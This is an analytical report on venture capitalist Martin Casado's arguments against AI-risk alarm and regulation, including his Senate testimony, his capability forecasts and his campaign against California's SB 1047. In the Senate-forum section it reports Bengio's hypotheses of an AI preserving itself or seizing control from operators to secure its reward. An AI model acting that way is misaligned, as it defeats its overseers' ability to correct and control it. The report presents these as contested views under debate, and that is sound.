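# Martin Casado on AI Risk and Regulation, 2023–2025

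## Who Casado is, and his case against AI alarm in 2023

Martin Casado is a computer scientist and a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. He leads its infrastructure investing, which includes many AI companies. From 2023 on, he argued publicly that little evidence supports fears of an AI catastrophe, and in 2024 he became one of the most active opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large AI models.

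The fear he argues against is usually called existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who worry about it worry most about frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available when they are released. There is also a dispute over open-weight models. Training an AI model produces billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a model is open-weight if anyone can download those numbers and run it. Casado usually says "open source", a term from ordinary software, where it means that anyone can read and change the code. The difference matters for one of his arguments, because nobody can read a file of weights line by line the way a programmer reads code.

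Casado came to AI from computer networking and security. He recalled in *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (2024) that the Defense Department had paid for supercomputers at his undergraduate university in Flagstaff, Arizona, and that his research on them led to a job in the weapons program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He worked there on simulation and security, spent time in the intelligence community, and earned a doctorate in computer systems at Stanford. He then co-founded Nicira, whose software moved control of a computer network from its switches to a central program. VMware bought the company for $1.26 billion in 2012, and he joined a16z four years later.

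Casado has a financial stake in the argument. a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) says the firm's funds hold investments in "numerous AI development firms", including open-source developers. Casado's own deals include World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional spaces, and the coding tool Cursor. In December 2023, days after he made his case to the Senate, a16z led a large funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Limits on open release would have hurt some of these holdings. His stake is a good reason to check his factual claims, but not to assume they are wrong.

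He discussed the subject on video in June 2023 with Marc Andreessen, the firm's cofounder, who had just published an essay on why AI would save the world. Casado joined from Washington, where he had been meeting regulators, and opened by asking "Will AI kill us all?" He was mostly there to draw Andreessen out, and the arguments listed in a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), such as the preference for open markets over regulation, are Andreessen's. The Information reported in a profile of Casado that he called the backlash against AI "absolutely shocking".

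The first joint document was a letter responding to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. Among other things, the order required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights (NTIA, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, 2024). A group of investors, founders and researchers, including Casado, published the letter four days later. McNamara, another signatory, wrote in *Open Source AI* (2023) that the order's broad definitions threatened open-source development, and with it American innovation and security. Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, was blunter a few months later, telling Axios in *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit established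 companies because they keep smaller rivals out.

On open weights, however, Biden had only asked for a consultation and a report, not imposed a ban. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, the academics Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani called the order "good news on paper", though they had concerns about the details.

### The Senate statement of December 2023

Casado set out his case most fully for the Senate. That autumn, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, which were roundtables without cameras. The eighth, on December 6, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and Axios listed Casado as a speaker alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the labor federation AFL-CIO.

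Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, listed three risks under the heading "The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era": AI doomerism, the prohibition of open source AI, and the strangling of AI at the expense of national security. All three are things people might do in response to AI. He acknowledged two dangers from the technology itself, cybersecurity threats and the misuse of consumer data, but only in part of one sentence, where he called them "real and immediate challenges" from which alarm diverts attention.

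Casado's case against doomerism is that a "loud chorus" predicts the end of humanity with "minimal or no data", the public panics, and legislators write rules that stifle useful work. Asking for evidence is fair, but he cited no study or figure himself. He also did not discuss how fast AI capabilities were growing, the starting point of his opponents' argument.

He argued at more length that open source code is safer because, as in peer review, thousands of people look for flaws and fix them, while flaws in a closed product can go unnoticed for years. He added that universities cannot afford to train large models, so academics could not take part in the research without open ones. The point about universities is probably the strongest in the statement, since it depends only on what training costs. The point about safety applies less well to AI than to software, because nobody can inspect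 weights as they would code, or recall them once they are released. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told the same forum that a few hundred dollars had been enough to strip the safety protections from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

Casado also wrote that licensing and "industry restraint" would produce rules that "incumbent behemoths" exploit to sideline startups, leaving a few corporations to decide the future of AI. He argued that a slower United States would lose ground to China in cybersecurity, intelligence and warfare, and then lose the chance to set the norms other countries follow. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a later a16z paper, reports that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. Casado was right that the American edge was not guaranteed, but Congress never restricted open weights, so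 the kind of prohibition he warned about can hardly explain the loss.

Three other statements to the forum show the views he was arguing against. One was from Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on deep learning. Another was from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops frontier models. The third was from Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has studied the control of smarter-than-human AI since 2000.

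Kaplan and Bourgon both said that the models of 2023 were not the danger. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, wrote that current systems posed no "imminent concern", and that almost everyone who has expected their own work to be one of history's biggest developments has been wrong. He worried about the trend. The computation behind the largest models was growing tenfold a year, larger models were predictably more capable, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble telescope, so there was plenty of room for the growth to continue. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, extrapolated much further. He argued that once people automate a task such as chess, machines soon surpass humans at it for good, and that the same would happen with science, persuasion and the pursuit of power. He thought human extinction was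 the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone learns to control it, because developers grow these systems more than they design them and do not know how they work.

Bengio gave three reasons why control might fail. A person could instruct a powerful system to preserve itself above all else. Developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend. And a system that learns from rewards might treat the reward as its goal and take control from its operators to secure it. He admitted that there are limits to how confident anyone can be about "dangers that have not been reproduced in a lab and studied empirically". This partly supports Casado, since in 2023 there was no direct evidence of an AI escaping human control. But "minimal or no data" poorly describes the scaling results Kaplan relied on, which Casado did not address.

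The main disagreement was over who should carry the burden of proof. Casado wanted evidence of danger before any new rules. Bengio wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to show that those systems were safe before full training and deployment, as a drug company must before it sells a drug. He also wanted a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful frontier model could be released openly. Bourgon asked for licensing, a registry of advanced chips and an international coalition to hold back smarter-than-human AI. So some of Casado's opponents in the room did want the licenses and limits on open release that he attributed to them.

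Casado's suspicion of regulatory capture has some force against Kaplan, who offered Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy as a prototype for regulation. It has little force against Bourgon, whose institute sells no models, or against Bengio, who feared concentrated power as much as Casado did and proposed several government-funded nonprofit labs spread across democracies to prevent it.

### The claim that the black box was solved

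Advocates of AI safety rules often point out that models are black boxes, meaning that nobody can explain how they reach their conclusions. Casado replied in his statement that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", and that this ensured the integrity of open source models. His comparison with ordinary software depended heavily on this factual claim, because the argument that many eyes make code safe is much weaker for model weights if people can't see inside the model.

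The claim was false, and people at the same forum contradicted it. Bourgon wrote that "we currently have no real understanding" of how these systems work. Kaplan, whose company had one of the leading teams in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), called it "a very difficult problem" but was optimistic about it.

The sentence also appears in the November letter to Biden and in a16z's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on language models, both with the wording "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The British text, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, also repeats the Senate statement's paragraphs on China. It replaces "America" with "U.K." in most places but keeps a line about how crucial "America's AI leadership" is. The firm was evidently reusing a template, so one careless sentence used in three documents is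 a more likely explanation than three separate attempts to deceive. The reuse also makes the Senate statement a weaker guide to Casado's personal views than his name at the top suggests.

The source of the idea is less certain. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, partly blamed Anthropic's publicity. In the autumn of 2023, the company had shown that a technique called a sparse autoencoder could split the internal activity of a small, one-layer language model into features that a person can recognize. Commercial models have dozens of layers. Commenters replied to Casper that Anthropic had never called the problem solved and that the error was a16z's own. The commenters have the stronger argument, because a result from a one-layer model doesn't support a claim about models in general.

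Casado and John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the letter, both conceded the point in 2024, reportedly in an exchange on X. The fullest account, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* from If Anyone Builds It, is hostile. It is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They quote Carmack as saying that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the claim was "clearly incorrect", though he added that the issue mattered little to him. They only paraphrase Casado, writing that he acknowledged "when pressed" that the claim was untrue, so it is unclear how much he conceded. They also write that, to their knowledge, neither the firm nor the signatories corrected the record with either government. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have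 known the claim was false.

In December 2026 the problem is still open, although researchers can do far more than they could in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an example from late 2024, when models tended to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce looked at which parts of a small Llama model were most active during that answer, and found parts associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the parts associated with dates and verses, the model answered correctly. This is real progress, but it is still a long way from reading a model like a program. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". *The Black Box Myth*, published by Tech Policy Press, accepts this about the networks' inner workings but argues that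 other parts of the technology are well understood.

The Transluce work helps Casado in one respect. Outsiders could study Llama only because Meta had released its weights. He could have correctly told the Senate that openness lets more people work on the black-box problem.

### The interview with Todd Young, March 2024

In March 2024 a16z posted a conversation between Casado and Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana who had helped run the forums. Because Casado was speaking only for himself, the interview is a better baseline than a shared text for judging whether his views later hardened.

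Casado was skeptical about AI risk and fairly relaxed about politics. He said that when he listened to people's concerns at an AI meeting, he had thought, "That's not AI. That's all computers." He argued that the internet had introduced some new dangers. One was asymmetric attack. The more a country built on the network, the more it exposed itself to terrorists who had no infrastructure of their own to lose. Another was growth so fast that things could get out of control. He said people were now attributing these properties to AI, and "they actually don't exist with AI", but he gave no argument for that last claim. He later turned his habit of asking what is new about AI, compared with computers in general, into his test of marginal risk.

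He also set himself apart from investors with an "almost libertarian bent". He called himself "a huge believer in the government", and described the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $53 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research, as one of the most significant laws for innovation in 50 years. He complained that the United States used to rush to master powerful new technologies but had begun to react first with fear.

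At the forum Young had asked Casado for his "P doom", his probability of a catastrophe for humanity, and Casado now asked him the same question. Young said it was low "but not non-existent", and that the country should hedge against such dangers by studying them before taking costlier action. "I love that," Casado replied. Young expected some instability in the short run but thought AI would lower the risk in the long run, and Casado agreed "a hundred percent". Some of this may have been courtesy to a guest, and Casado gave no number of his own. Still, he accepted without objection that there was a small risk of catastrophe, which he had not done in the Senate statement.

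Casado told Young that the national discussion was becoming "much more reasonable" and that he had gained a lot of faith in the process. They did not discuss SB 1047, which had been introduced in the California Senate the month before.

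## His 2024 forecasts about AI capabilities, and what happened

Casado expected AI to improve as other software had, with real gains in one area after another but no machine that could do most kinds of work. His views on policy depended heavily on this expectation. He explained it most fully to Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who had helped test GPT-4 for dangerous behavior before OpenAI released it. Their debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, came out on June 28, 2024. Labenz had meant to talk mostly about regulation, but they spent the first hour on capabilities because their disagreement about policy turned out to follow from their disagreement about what AI would be able to do.

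Casado returned to the subject in August, in *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, an episode of Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan's podcast. Krishnan was then Casado's colleague at a16z. Investors in AI companies usually have reason to talk up what AI will do, so Casado's stake doesn't explain this skepticism very well, although a plateau suited his case against new rules.

### Why he expected progress to level off

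Casado started from the variety of tasks in the world. A set of tasks is heavy-tailed if most of the distinct tasks in it are rare. He gave the example of Google searches. Perhaps 90% of searches are for common queries, but most distinct queries are ones that hardly anyone makes. A system that handles the common requests can look almost finished even though it can't yet handle most kinds of request.

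He then described a startup founder selling a chatbot for an IT help desk. The bot answers 90% of the tickets, so it seems to remove 90% of the work. But most of those tickets are password resets, which were easy to automate anyway, and people still have to handle half of the distinct problems. For example, suppose 1,000 tickets cover 100 different problems. The bot answers 800 password resets, which count as one problem, and 100 tickets that cover 49 others. People handle the remaining 100 tickets, which cover the other 50 problems.

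The arithmetic is correct, and any buyer should ask for both numbers, but it doesn't show that AI systems will remain unable to solve the rare problems. That depends on whether a system that learns to solve the common problems also gets better at the rare ones. Casado thought language models mostly would not.

Casado based this on how he understood language models to work. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Casado compared this to kernel smoothing, a statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging nearby known values, giving the closest the most weight. These estimates become less reliable where data is sparse. He therefore expected a model to do roughly what an average person would do, and to get worse in the tail of the distribution, where examples are rare. He summed this up as "distribution in, distribution out".

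He allowed that averaging can produce something new that lies between known points, but he didn't think a model could look at the world and form new concepts. People had spent thousands of years reducing the world to ideas such as "tree" and "rock", and in his view the models only recovered the structure that people had already put into their text, much as a compression program does.

Kernel smoothing is a reasonable description of one step inside these models, the step that takes weighted averages. But a large model repeats that step through dozens of layers, with other computations in between, so the limits of a single step don't apply to the whole model.

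His third argument came from the history of computing. In August he said that growth in bit rates, processor cycles and memory "always asymptotes 100% of the time", meaning it flattens toward a limit. The resulting curve is a sigmoid, whose early part is easy to mistake for exponential growth. He added that systems often level off and then "go up on new fixes". This matters because processors and memory improved enormously over several decades through one fix after another, so the flattening of each curve is little help in predicting when overall progress will stop.

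Models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation, but Casado's last argument, about cost, was that each equal improvement takes about ten times as much computation as the one before. Kaplan had described the same pattern to the Senate and drawn the opposite conclusion, because the computation used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year. If both figures were right, models would keep improving in roughly equal steps for as long as developers could pay for the computation.

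Labenz agreed that progress would probably level off at some point, but argued that AI would not have to improve forever to become more capable than people. He compared this to the old joke about two men who meet a bear in the woods, in which one puts on his running shoes because he only has to outrun the other man.

Casado answered that the world is too chaotic for any computer to predict for long, and gave weather more than about 15 days ahead as an example. Labenz said that people don't simulate the world either, but look at their situation, think about their goals and pick a sensible next step. He argued that an AI that did this better than a person would already be a reason to think about safeguards. Casado replied that acting in the physical world does require simulating it, and that in language he saw no sign that models would be good at anything new. Labenz's argument was stronger,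 because the limits on simulation that Casado described also apply to people.

Labenz also cited as evidence Evo, a model from the Arc Institute that had learned to predict the next letter in the DNA of bacteria and the viruses that infect them. When researchers altered an important gene, its predictions of what should follow became much less certain, so they could use it to find essential genes although nobody had trained it to do that. Casado said he fully expected more results like this, but that they extended computer simulation to another specialized domain. Labenz said he was "still a little confused around what would count" as evidence against Casado's view. Casado's test was whether a model could simulate chaotic systems for longer than conventional programs can, which no human scientist could do unaided.

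### The forecasts that failed

In August 2024 Krishnan asked whether the steady improvement from one GPT model to the next would continue. Casado said it would not, and that "these things are slowing down" already. This is the easiest of his claims to check, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tracked their progress on software tasks for years. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time.

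Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added longer tasks in November 2026 and again found rapid improvement, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

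In Casado's favor, the standard chart probably exaggerates how fast the leading models were improving when he spoke. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks are not much easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models were in that lower range then, but they have since gone far beyond it, so his forecast was wrong.

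Casado had allowed for new fixes, and one arrived within a month. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many solutions and developers reward the correct ones. A model trained this way can find solutions that were never in its training text, which also weakens the averaging argument.

Casado was definite that language models do not reason beyond their training distribution. He told Labenz that language was not a general form of reasoning, and told Krishnan that the idea of emergent reasoning in these models had "largely been debunked". When Krishnan objected that many people would disagree, Casado weakened his claim to say that there was no strong evidence for such reasoning.

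There is now strong evidence from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein (2026) writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called the solution "an incredible accomplishment".

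Casado could reply that he had made an exception for mathematics. He told Labenz that AI does well in "axiomatic areas", where fixed rules narrow the search, and a mathematician did work with Claude on the Riemann proof. This is a fair defense of part of his view, but not of his claim about averaging, because generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis and their writings contained no proof to average. He had also expected a model that is good in one domain to be poor in others, but Rubinstein checked the proof with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of models.

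His view holds up better on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So models are still better at solving well-defined problems than at deciding which problems are worth solving, which is close to the distinction Casado was making.

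He also dismissed recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will build better AI, which will build better AI again. He told Labenz that nuclear reactions and living things can grow exponentially, but that there was no indication computer systems ever would. He saw nothing to discuss until someone had "even a shred of evidence" of it. This was a reasonable description of mid-2024, but it has held up poorly as a forecast.

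Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analyzing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

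Two readers of the assessment drew conclusions that bear on Casado's sigmoid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier rate and a plausible link to AI. Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

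None of this is a machine that improves itself without people. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development". But there is now a good deal more than the shred of evidence Casado had asked for before he would discuss the subject.

### Agents, and the one-dollar bet

Labenz asked whether, in 2027, Casado could give an AI assistant an invitation to a New York event and have it book the flight and hotel. "I think we'll get 80% there with these agentic systems," Casado said. He expected the remaining cases to prove very hard, and people to then start changing websites to suit the agents. He compared this to farming. A machine that can pick any strawberry is too expensive, but a farmer can plant strawberries in neat rows with visual markers so that a simpler machine can pick them.

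The deadline has not arrived, and "80% there" could mean 80% of bookings or 80% of the different kinds of booking, which by his own argument are very different. The best recent figures are for AI research, not travel. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

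Casado would have predicted that unevenness. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar case with more data. He found that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time were 33 times longer than what OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times longer than what Google saw. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and agents fail at the messy parts. But success rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, so progress does not seem to have flattened.

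He was right that people would adapt software to agents. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for programs and online services to offer their functions to AI models, and other companies soon adopted it. An agent using it doesn't have to navigate a page designed for people. It is harder to tell whether this makes up for a lack of general ability, as Casado expected, or just makes capable agents more convenient.

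Casado's best forecast was that no single company would dominate the AI market. In mid-2024, many people expected OpenAI or a few large companies to pull away from everyone else. Casado thought the economics worked against the leader, which has to pay about ten times more for each further gain, while its rivals can catch up cheaply by learning from its models' outputs. Labenz replied that a leader's AI might eventually do so much valuable work that nobody else could match the leader's budget. He also noted that three companies already dominated the public rankings. Casado conceded that both were good points, but offered to bet a dollar that in two years there would not be "a clear leader that has 80% of the market".

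Labenz was willing to take some version of the bet. They agreed to work out the terms later, and he invited listeners to help put them on a prediction market. It seems nobody did, at least publicly. The two hadn't yet settled whether "the market" meant chatbot users, business customers or revenue.

Casado would very probably have won by most definitions. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* describes how traders on the betting site Kalshi first favored OpenAI to have the top-ranked model at the end of 2025, briefly preferred Elon Musk's xAI in March, and then moved toward Google. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in its top three places. Rankings measure quality, not sales, but a company would be unlikely to hold 80% of the market while its rivals kept overtaking it. The forecast also suited Casado's firm, which invests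 in challengers such as Mistral, but that doesn't make it less correct. Labenz was partly right too, since there are still few companies at the very top.

### The claims too vague to score

When Labenz asked what to expect over the next two or three years, Casado said, "I don't think that there's any step change", and that he didn't expect anything to alter the nature of computers or software. Labenz answered that smooth improvement can still have sudden effects once a model becomes good enough for some practical use, and Casado agreed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) later described such a case. He wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, were only incrementally better than earlier models but had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could suddenly handle much harder coding problems. It is unclear from Casado's wording whether this counts as a step change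 or as more of the steady progress he expected.

The sigmoid forecast has the same weakness. It gives no date or level at which progress should stop, so another year of rapid growth can always be read as the steep part of the curve. Events could contradict the forecast only once he added that the slowdown had already begun.

Self-driving cars were his favorite precedent. He recalled the excitement when a Stanford team won a Pentagon-sponsored race for driverless vehicles in the 2000s. Twenty years and nearly $100 billion later, he said, the cost of a driverless ride was still three times Uber's. He thought the cars already drove better than people in many situations, and he expected modest changes to streets to help with the rest.

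The evidence supports him on safety. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, published a comparison in 2025 covering 56.7 million miles, in which its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo did this research itself, though it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Its paid rides also grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a year later, without cities having to rebuild their streets. But Casado's claim was about the cost of each ride, and a company can grow quickly while losing money on every trip. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's cost per ride, so nobody outside the company can say whether his factor of three was right in 2024 or how far it has fallen since.

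## The campaign against California's SB 1047, and his warnings about regulation

By the time Casado's debate with Labenz came out, the California Senate had passed SB 1047, a bill about AI catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. Casado decided that fighting it was the best use of his time.

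### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on how much computation or money goes into training a model. The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computation cost more than $100 million.

A separate rule applied to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible, as Luisa Rodriguez explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

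Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its own control, and publish a safety plan. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". A critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight; or another harm of similar gravity. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

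The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, and 30% for later violations. Lawmakers excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to the marginal-risk test Casado asked for.

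Wiener narrowed the bill considerably. The version the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in the spring had no minimum cost, and Wiener added the $100 million condition by the start of July. The largest changes came on August 15, and Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that had helped write the bill. Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications and a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care", and made the $10 million floor for fine-tuning permanent.

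The Assembly passed the bill on August 28. The vote was 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate approved the amended version the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### Casado's campaign and his firm's

Casado campaigned mostly through posts on X and interviews. In July he and the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica wrote an article for The Economist defending open-source AI. He gave his fullest account of the bill in an August interview with Sriram Krishnan, recorded about a week before the Assembly vote. He said there that "nobody told me to do this", not even the firm's founders. He described himself as a moderate Democrat who had last spoken up about politics some 25 years earlier, when the government was trying to control cryptography. Brice (2024) called his effort a "winning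 crusade" in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*.

a16z lobbied in its own name. In a formal letter to Wiener on August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill violated the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce, and that it duplicated existing laws against bioweapons and cyberattacks. Casado did not make the constitutional argument in the interview, but much of the rest of his case matches the firm's, so his sincerity about a personal cause doesn't make him an independent witness.

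Casado also criticized the bill's backers. He called Wiener "a rogue politician" and dismissed its best-known scientific supporters, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, as two Canadians with no experience of technology policy. He said that supporters had kept the bill "pretty secret until pretty late", although Wiener's outline had been public since September 2023. He also said that every founder he had spoken to opposed the bill, but Calvin told 80,000 Hours that at least two AI startups, Imbue and Notion, supported it.

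Opposition was still broad. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li both opposed the bill. Mozilla (2024), the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, raised concerns together with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organizations central to open AI development. Meta, Microsoft and Google also sent lawmakers long letters, according to The Markup (2024), which described the technology giants as vocal opponents. Their opposition counts against Casado's argument about regulatory capture, since it suggests they did not expect to gain from SB 1047.

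Casado's better version of the argument concerned Anthropic. The company had asked for many of the August changes, and according to Fortune (2024) it then judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs". Casado pointed out that Anthropic spends heavily on safety, so a court deciding what counted as reasonable care might hold everyone else to its standard. The final text supports him, since courts were to consider whether a developer's safety plan was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models.

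Casado wrote on X that the August amendments "are window dressing", as quoted in SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. Several were more substantial than that. Two weeks earlier, his own firm had attacked the perjury clause and the powers of the Frontier Model Division at length, and Wiener removed both. But Casado mainly objected to regulating models at all, when the state could instead regulate what people do with them, and no amendment addressed that objection.

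### Startups and the threshold

Casado told Krishnan that $100 million "is not a lot", even for startups. He called this a "fairly biased view" because he worked with private companies planning training runs of that size. He then gave what he considered a more neutral example, a startup that raises $130 million and spends 80% of it on processors over five years, all for one model. That comes to $104 million, so a fairly modest company might exceed the threshold. Nobody could say for certain whether abandoned or repeated runs counted.

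The example leaves out the bill's other condition, that training use more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models, estimates that the largest models released by August 2024 used around 4 or 5 × 10^25. It estimates that Mistral Large 2, from the French developer that a16z had backed, used 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Amodei. So a company could compete near the frontier in 2024 without being covered by the bill.

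The firm made a similar mistake in its letter, which warned that at least three models already exceeded the 3 × 10^25 limit for fine-tuning. But the three were GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1, and the figures were for training them from scratch. The limit applied to the computation used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, and in August 2024 there were no covered models.

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill would cover "only large labs, not startups". Calvin told 80,000 Hours that people in San Francisco might call a company worth $20 billion a startup, but that anyone who can spend $100 million on one model can afford to test it. He put the cost of complying at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, or up to about $9 million for a model at the threshold. This is an advocate's rough estimate,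 based on conversations with people familiar with the work, but neither Casado nor the firm offered a competing figure.

Casado's claim about 10^26 is easier to check. Ten months after Biden's executive order used the same number, he said that the industry "caught up to that number within a year and a half", with small companies following very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI, not a small company, released in February 2025. Casado was wrong when he said it, though a year and a half would have been a good forecast for the industry's leaders.

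The same data supports his broader warning that a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Casado compared the threshold to US limits on computing power from the 1990s. According to his firm's letter, Washington had restricted exports of "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone.

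SB 1047 had two provisions to address this problem. A state agency would update the number of operations every year from 2027, and the $100 million condition would stay in place, rising only with inflation. As computation got cheaper, a small company could pass 10^26 operations and still be exempt because it had spent less than that amount. The firm objected to the updates too, saying they gave the state unchecked discretion. That worry is reasonable, but because the firm also objected to a fixed threshold, it would be hard to write one it would accept.

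### Open models and Meta's decision in Europe

Casado said Meta might stop releasing open models if SB 1047 became law, because its training runs cost more than $100 million. He said Meta had already held models back in the European Union over "similar legislation".

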